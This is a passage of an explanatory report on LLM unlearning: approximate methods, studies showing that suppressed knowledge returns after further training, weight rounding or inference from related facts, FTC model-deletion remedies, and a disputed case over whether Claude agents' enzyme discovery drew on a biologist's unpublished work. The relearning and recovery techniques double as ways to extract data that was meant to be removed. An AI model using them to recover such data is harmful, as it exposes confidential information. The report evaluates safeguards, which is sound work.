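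*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that even SISA's guarantee is perfect only when people choose what to delete without regard to the published models. A client who demands deletion because the assistant named the target does not meet this condition.

### Approximate methods

Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust its weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, describe the usual goal as minimizing:

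total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, the retain loss falls as the model gets better at everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of the unwanted text. Its forget loss is the average of log Pr(text), which has no minimum because a probability can always get closer to zero. The method can therefore keep changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and these changes can damage the model's other abilities.

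**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** treats the unwanted text as an answer that users dislike. It compares the text's current probability with its probability under the original model. If *r* is the ratio of the two and β is a setting that engineers choose, NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with relative strength:

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

The strength is 1 at the start, when *r* is 1. If β is 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely than before. NPO therefore tends to do less damage than gradient ascent.

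**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes the model's activations instead of its answers. For each token of the unwanted text, it minimizes ‖*h* − *c* · *u*‖², where *h* is the model's activations, *u* is a random direction and *c* sets the scale. The model then processes the unwanted topic much as it would noise.

The damage to a model's other abilities depends on how aggressively engineers remove the information. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an unlearning method called RMU to remove knowledge about cyberattacks from Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.1 to 52.8 percent. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a version of the same model, which kept 99.2 percent of its reasoning score but forgot little. Another method, PALU,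 scored 93 percent on their measure of forgetting but halved the reasoning score.

Some of the damage is hard to notice. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that removing information about one person or brand can make a model less accurate about others with similar internal representations, even if they seem unrelated. The model often still answers fluently but wrongly, and checking that the requested information is gone does not reveal the problem. If the bank removed information about Juniper's target this way, the assistant might start giving clients wrong information about another company.

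### Whether the information is gone

A model that no longer answers a question may still hold the answer. Deeb and Roger devised a way to tell the difference. They removed facts from Llama 3 8B, trained the model again on four-fifths of those facts, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that do not reveal one another, such as the years of unrelated events. If the model's answers on the last fifth improved, the knowledge must have come from its weights. They measured:

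recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method tested, so most of the information had remained in the model.

The results were better for facts learned in fine-tuning, which is the Juniper case. Deeb and Roger taught the model made-up birthdays and then removed them. Two methods, one of them a form of gradient ascent, kept the recovery rate below 35 percent. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2 percent on the same multiple-choice questions, so the treated models may have been doing little more than guessing. The recovery rate after RMU was still high. The test used only one dataset, and Deeb and Roger caution that a low rate does not prove removal, because the facts could remain in the model, each hidden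 separately.

The newer studies mostly confirm that suppression is common. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with RMU and with a defense of their own. They found that unlearning mainly changes the few directions in the activations that vary most from text to text. Further training on similar text quickly reverses those changes. By their approximation, the share of a change that further training undoes is:

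1 − e^(−*k*σ²*T*)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *k* is a constant. If training undoes 95 percent of the change in one direction, it undoes only 3 percent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their defense therefore excludes the highest-variance directions from the forget loss. It worked best when combined with two earlier techniques. The table shows accuracy on the facts they tried to remove, where guessing scores about 25 percent.

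| Subject | Original model | RMU | RMU, after further training | Combined defense | Combined defense, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

On the cyberattack questions, further training restored about 90 percent of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 18 percent with the combined defense. The defense also left the MMLU score almost unchanged, at 64.7 percent. This is progress, though Xiao and colleagues did not test the defense against manipulative prompts or weight compression.

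A low recovery rate can also mean that unlearning broke the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models appeared to resist relearning only because their general behavior had collapsed. A model retrained without the data is a better standard for comparison. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a new method slowed relearning more than gradient ascent and NPO did but still fell short of a retrained model.

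**Recovery after harmless training.** Further training can restore removed information even when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned about 200 fictional authors and made it forget ten of them. They then trained it on harmless questions and tested whether it could again give the ten authors' full names. Training on questions that asked for different authors' full names restored many more of the ten names than training on other questions about the ten, which restored few. Yoon and colleagues explain that unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers, and training on the same wording restored it.

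When the unwanted questions were reworded in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 steps of unlearning, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. Training a model to refuse to answer was even less durable than unlearning.

Studies disagree about whether further training on unrelated text can restore forgotten information. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples related to the forgotten subject restored it fully, but unrelated samples did not. In one of Yoon and colleagues' tests, filler text in mock Latin restored about as much as text on the subject. Until someone explains the difference, the bank should assume that ordinary updates can undo unlearning. Its next round of fine-tuning would probably include deal memos written from the same template as Juniper's, so the bank would have to test the assistant again afterward.

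Compression can have the same effect. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which can erase the small changes that unlearning made. Qian, Zhang and colleagues found that rounding restored 85.7 percent of the answers to direct questions that gradient ascent had suppressed in Llama 3.1 8B. Recovery rates ranged from 0 to 96 percent across the three models, six unlearning methods and three recovery techniques they tested. No unlearning method made a model forget thoroughly, resisted recovery and preserved reasoning all at once.

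**Recovery through related facts.** A model can also infer a deleted fact from others. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can no longer state that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but can still state that they have the same parents. For each of two models, the researchers chose 100 facts about the Harry Potter books and looked for chains of other facts that implied them. Their score is 0 if the model's confidence in those chains is unchanged, and 1 if unlearning has broken them all.

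With one version of NPO, removing only the 100 facts from Gemma 4 31B gave a score of 0.39. Also removing every supporting fact that had been found raised the score to almost 1, but the model then gave its original answer to only 20 percent of questions about nearby facts, down from 93 percent. Removing just enough facts to break each chain gave a score of 0.58 and kept 84 percent of those answers. With gradient ascent, removing everything reduced both the share of original answers to nearby questions and the model's reasoning score to zero.

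The problem was smaller for Qwen3.5-27B, where removing only the 100 facts with gradient ascent already scored 0.80. The score also measures whether a model still holds the supporting facts, not whether it would combine them when answering a question. But the trade-off would be difficult for the bank, because some of the facts that point to Juniper's target, such as its products and main competitors, are public and the asset managers need them.

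### What an unlearned model can prove

Suppose the fine-tuned assistant recommends the target in 50 percent of runs, and still does so in 48 percent after approximate unlearning. The Juniper file may have made no difference, or the unlearning may have failed.

A fall to 10 percent would be ambiguous too. Gradient ascent on a memo that names the target trains the model to avoid the name, so the recommendation rate could fall even if the memo had never influenced it. The bank can check this by applying the same procedure to the original model, which never trained on the file. If that model's rate also falls sharply, say from 22 to 5 percent, much of the effect comes from the procedure. For a secret in the pretraining data, there may be no such model for comparison.

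Approximate unlearning is also weak evidence of compliance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing an answer, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which it defines as equivalence to a model retrained without the data. It reviews three groups of methods that adjust a model's weights and finds that none achieves true forgetting. A model that regains the deal's facts after fine-tuning or compression still possessed them in a practical sense, if such changes are a realistic part of the assistant's use.

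A bank that claims to have removed a file should say which procedure it used and keep records of it. For exact unlearning, it should keep the list of remaining documents, the training settings and the saved weights so that an auditor can repeat the work. For an approximate method, it should report extraction tests from before and after further training, along with results for a retrained model if it can afford one.

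### Deletion, retraining and filters as legal remedies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica. In a later case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept photos after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models it had developed from users' photos. The order's definition covers models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021).

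Under wording like that, access is enough, so the Juniper client would not have to show that the model retained or used the deal. This avoids the hardest questions of proof. Deletion also removes the reward for breaking the rules. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's view that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from "any algorithm developed using it." In a statement reproduced in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception."

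The objection to deletion is that it can be out of proportion to the wrong. The bank could easily delete a model fine-tuned on 500 documents and train another on 499, but deleting a large pretrained model because of one leaked memo would destroy everything else it had learned. Christina Lee concludes in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the remedy is often inappropriate, and notes that regulators and litigants now also seek it when the harm comes from how people use a model rather than how a company made it. The FTC may be retreating from the remedy. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem." On the same day in March 2026, the FTC released a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas that required no deletion.

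A court should have an independent expert preserve a sealed copy of the Juniper model before the bank deletes it, because afterward nobody can test whether the file influenced the purchase. If the developer has already published the weights, a deletion order cannot eliminate every copy.

Retraining without the data is the most reliable way to remove the secret and keep the model useful. Its main drawback is that it is expensive for large models. It also can't undo a purchase the manager has already made.

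An output filter checks the assistant's answers and blocks those that contain the secret. It is quick to install, easy to remove and doesn't affect the model's other abilities. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient in standard conditions against word-for-word copying of copyrighted text, where the harm lies in the output itself. Filtering works less well for inside information, because the model still holds the deal's facts and could recommend a rival's shares instead. Its refusals could also reveal the target's name, as they could with the watch list.

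The right remedy also depends on how long the information must stay secret. Juniper's secret loses most of its value when the companies announce the deal, so taking the assistant away from the asset managers until then may protect the client better than months of work on unlearning. A patient's medical history or a secret formula may need protection for decades, which makes the cost of retraining easier to justify.

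## A disputed case: Claude's enzyme discovery and unpublished research in Copenhagen

In September 2026, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, asked whether Anthropic's model Claude had drawn on his team's unpublished research. The dispute raises the same questions as Project Juniper, but no outsider has been able to compare the unpublished work with the training data and the records of what the model did.

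### The announcement

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The system, which Anthropic calls ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), occurs in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and an array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The array resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defense that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but ART's function is still unknown.

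Anthropic also released a preprint, a paper that outside experts have not yet reviewed. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. Over 949 sessions, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

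ART came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". Before writing this up, it counted the repeats, checked whether known systems had similar ones and looked for earlier papers.

The enzyme was already known. As MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) points out, the agents found a repeating pattern around it, not a new DNA sequence. The dispute is therefore mainly about who first noticed the array and the partner gene.

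### What Mestre does and does not allege

Mestre told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the newspaper's story, says that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. The team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and has not published its findings. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with Claude.

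He told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*). He told the Turkish news agency Anadolu in an interview that they had found the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins (Sabah, October 16, 2026, *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası*).

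Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He told Anadolu that he could not say whether his data had helped Claude reach its result. He told CNN it was more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Even if Claude found the system independently, he would call the work AI-assisted science.

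Some headlines go further. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (Martínez Ron, 2026) presents the biologist as suspecting that AI stole his ideas. He has said he will stop using Claude.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system." This does not answer Mestre, whose work is unpublished. Anthropic addressed Mestre's case by saying that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) carried the same statement on September 28.

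Anthropic did not reply to CNN's request for comment, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), a news site's summary of the dispute. Recul also reports that a preprint on the work appeared on October 11 on bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers. The preprint is Anthropic's own account, and Mestre's account also rests on material that outsiders cannot inspect.

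### Access: could the findings have reached the agents?

Mestre says the findings reached Claude through his own conversations with it. The agents in Anthropic's lab could have received the findings only if they had also entered the training data of Mythos 5 or a source that the agents could read.

Anthropic's statement, if accurate, rules out direct training on the conversations. Its training notice allows training on some conversations, but the two are compatible if Anthropic left all of those out of the training data for the model that ran the search. Anthropic could settle this by confirming which models the statement covers and whether it also covers text derived from conversations, such as summaries or practice questions that another model wrote.

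Only conversations from before Anthropic finished collecting the training data could have affected the weights. Mestre said his team knew of the repeats "more than one year ago", which means by about September 2025. Conversations about the enzymes may have begun years before anyone mentioned the array. Mestre has the dated conversations, and Anthropic has the training data and the records of which account settings applied. An independent expert could search the data for passages from the team's drafts without either side showing its files to the other. A match would prove access. If a complete search found nothing, it would be much less likely that the information came through training, though a search for exact wording could miss a paraphrase.

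Mestre also told Anadolu that extensions let Claude read parts of his research environment, including project files in Google Drive and messages in Slack. More of his material may therefore have reached Anthropic's systems, but connecting his account would not normally let agents in someone else's session open the same files. The agents could more easily have found a conference abstract or a thesis page online, since at least one of them searched the literature. Anthropic's access logs would show every page they opened, and whether the agent described the repeats before or after its search.

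Nobody has reported an independent check of the training data or the logs. Mestre wants AI companies to ask for explicit consent instead of relying on unclear default settings, and to separate the data a model sees in use from its training data. Mestre also wants users to be able to audit which connected services an agent can reach, which would already have settled part of this dispute.

Even proof of access would not settle whether Anthropic owed the team a duty of confidentiality. According to Recul, Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. As *Heppner* showed, a private account may offer little legal protection if its terms let the provider use or disclose what the customer enters.

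### Possession: does the model know the findings without the DNA?

The natural test is to ask Mythos 5 about the system without giving it the database, a web search or any other tool. This resembles the date-only recall query for share prices. If the model can describe the array only when given the DNA, there is no sign that it learned the array in training.

The questions should concern details that appear in the team's drafts but not in published papers, and that a biologist could not easily guess. Mistakes in the drafts would be especially useful. If an early draft gave the wrong length for a gene and the model repeated it, independent analysis of the DNA would be a poor explanation. The nickname "jumbotron" would be as poor a canary as "Juniper". News reports have also used it since September, so a newer model could have learned it from them.

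Suppose an expert writes 20 questions with four possible answers each. Someone who guesses would get five right on average, and would get 12 or more right less than once in a thousand attempts. But a model that knows a lot about phages may do better than chance even if it has never seen the drafts. The expert should therefore give the same questions to models that could not have trained on the drafts, and to biologists outside the team.

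A high score compared with those controls would show that the model possessed the information, but not that the agents used it in their search. A low score would make possession less likely without disproving it. Mestre has the drafts needed to write the questions, and Anthropic has the exact version of the model, but nobody has reported running this test.

### Use: would the search have succeeded without the conversations?

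The ideal comparison is between Mythos 5 and a copy trained without the conversations. Retraining a model of that size for one dispute is unrealistic, and if Anthropic's statement is correct, Mythos 5 is already that copy. A cheaper option is to repeat the search with a model whose training data ends before the conversations took place.

But Mestre's team has used Anthropic's models for about three years, so a model older than all the conversations would probably be too weak to run the search. If it failed, lack of skill could be why. A model from just before the team noticed the repeats would be a fairer comparison, although it might have learned from earlier conversations that the enzymes were worth examining.

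Testing another developer's model might be better still. It would have to be about as capable as Mythos 5, with a cutoff before the September announcement and no web access, and the team must not have shared the findings with that developer too. If such a model found ART, that would prove the conversations were unnecessary for the discovery, but not that Mythos 5 had made it without them.

One failed rerun would mean little, because the original agents found ART by following a side path. If a search had a 30 percent chance of finding it, three reruns would all miss it about a third of the time. The original search used 215.6 million tokens, so several reruns are much more practical than retraining.

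A narrower test would give a model the same stretch of DNA and ask what is unusual about it. This would be easy to repeat hundreds of times, but it covers only the last step of the discovery. Anything learned in training might have mattered earlier, when the agent chose to look beside that particular enzyme, so the test has to include that choice.

The expert could also edit the repeats out of the DNA. If Mythos 5 still described an array with the correct spacing, the information must have come from somewhere other than the sequence it was reading. If it reported nothing unusual, that would suggest its description depends on the DNA, although a memory could still have guided the choice of enzyme.

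Anthropic is best placed to run these tests, because it has the model, the original instructions and the session records. Outsiders could attempt the version that uses another developer's model if they can obtain the database. Nobody has reported a result from any of these tests.

### Independent route: how likely is the finding from public data?

Biologists have found many molecular systems by searching databases of DNA and proteins. The McGovern Institute (2025) reported that a broad search of natural diversity had uncovered TIGR systems, which use RNA guides to find specific sites in DNA. The scientists who found ART's repeats only had to notice them, which they could do without knowing the repeats' function.

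Mestre's strongest evidence of overlap is that both groups found the same genes in the same viruses. This is weaker than it sounds, because two groups that search the same genomes for the same kind of enzyme should find the same genes. Shared errors or arbitrary choices would be stronger evidence. The names do not match, but Anthropic's team could have chosen a new name regardless of where the finding came from.

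Other scientists seem to have known of related systems. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "Many of us know about these systems", though it is unclear from the brief quotation whether he meant the array or only the enzymes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system "in some ways similar". However, although the enzyme had appeared in earlier studies, Anthropic knows of none that described the array. If many specialists had examined the enzyme and missed the array, an independent discovery would be less likely.

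The importance of this can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance, before anyone knew the result, that Mythos 5 had retained the team's findings, and that a model with the findings would report ART 90 percent of the time. If a model without them would report it 50 percent of the time, the match raises the chance that Mythos 5 had them only to about 9 percent. If a model without them would succeed 1 percent of the time, the chance rises to 83 percent:

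(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

Nobody has measured this success rate. Researchers could estimate it by rerunning the search with models that could not have seen the findings, and experts could help by checking how many earlier searches covered the same viruses.

### Human route: what did the people directing the search know?

The information could also have come through people, which is closer to the explanation Mestre finds more plausible. Anthropic's scientists chose to search for reverse transcriptases, and Mestre told Anadolu that experts had prepared the dataset beforehand. Recul quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein as observing that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. One of them might have heard about the repeats at a conference or from a colleague, without seeing anything Mestre had entered into Claude.

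Anthropic's accounts of the human role differ. According to its announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the lab work. Bot Mutiny writes that the technical report describes a first phase "without human intervention" and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The accounts are consistent if the agents noticed the array in the first phase and people directed only the later analysis.

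Anthropic's announcement describes one team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments, so it matters which training data that team could open. Anthropic says the biology team cannot see user conversations. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 user conversations from a single week, which shows that the company can study conversations on a large scale but does not contradict that statement. Logs of who opened Mestre's conversations would be better evidence than either the statement or the analysis.

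Anthropic also holds the full prompt, any earlier versions of it, the records of previous searches and the authors' messages. This material could show that someone had pointed the agents toward jumbo phages or repeats, or had rerun the search until it produced an expected result. If it contained no such hint, Anthropic's account of the first phase would be more credible, though the material would not include everything the authors had heard. Nobody has reported an outside review of it. If an author had learned of the repeats from a colleague and steered the search toward them, the discovery would be less autonomous than Anthropic announced, but Claude would not have used Mestre's conversations to make it.
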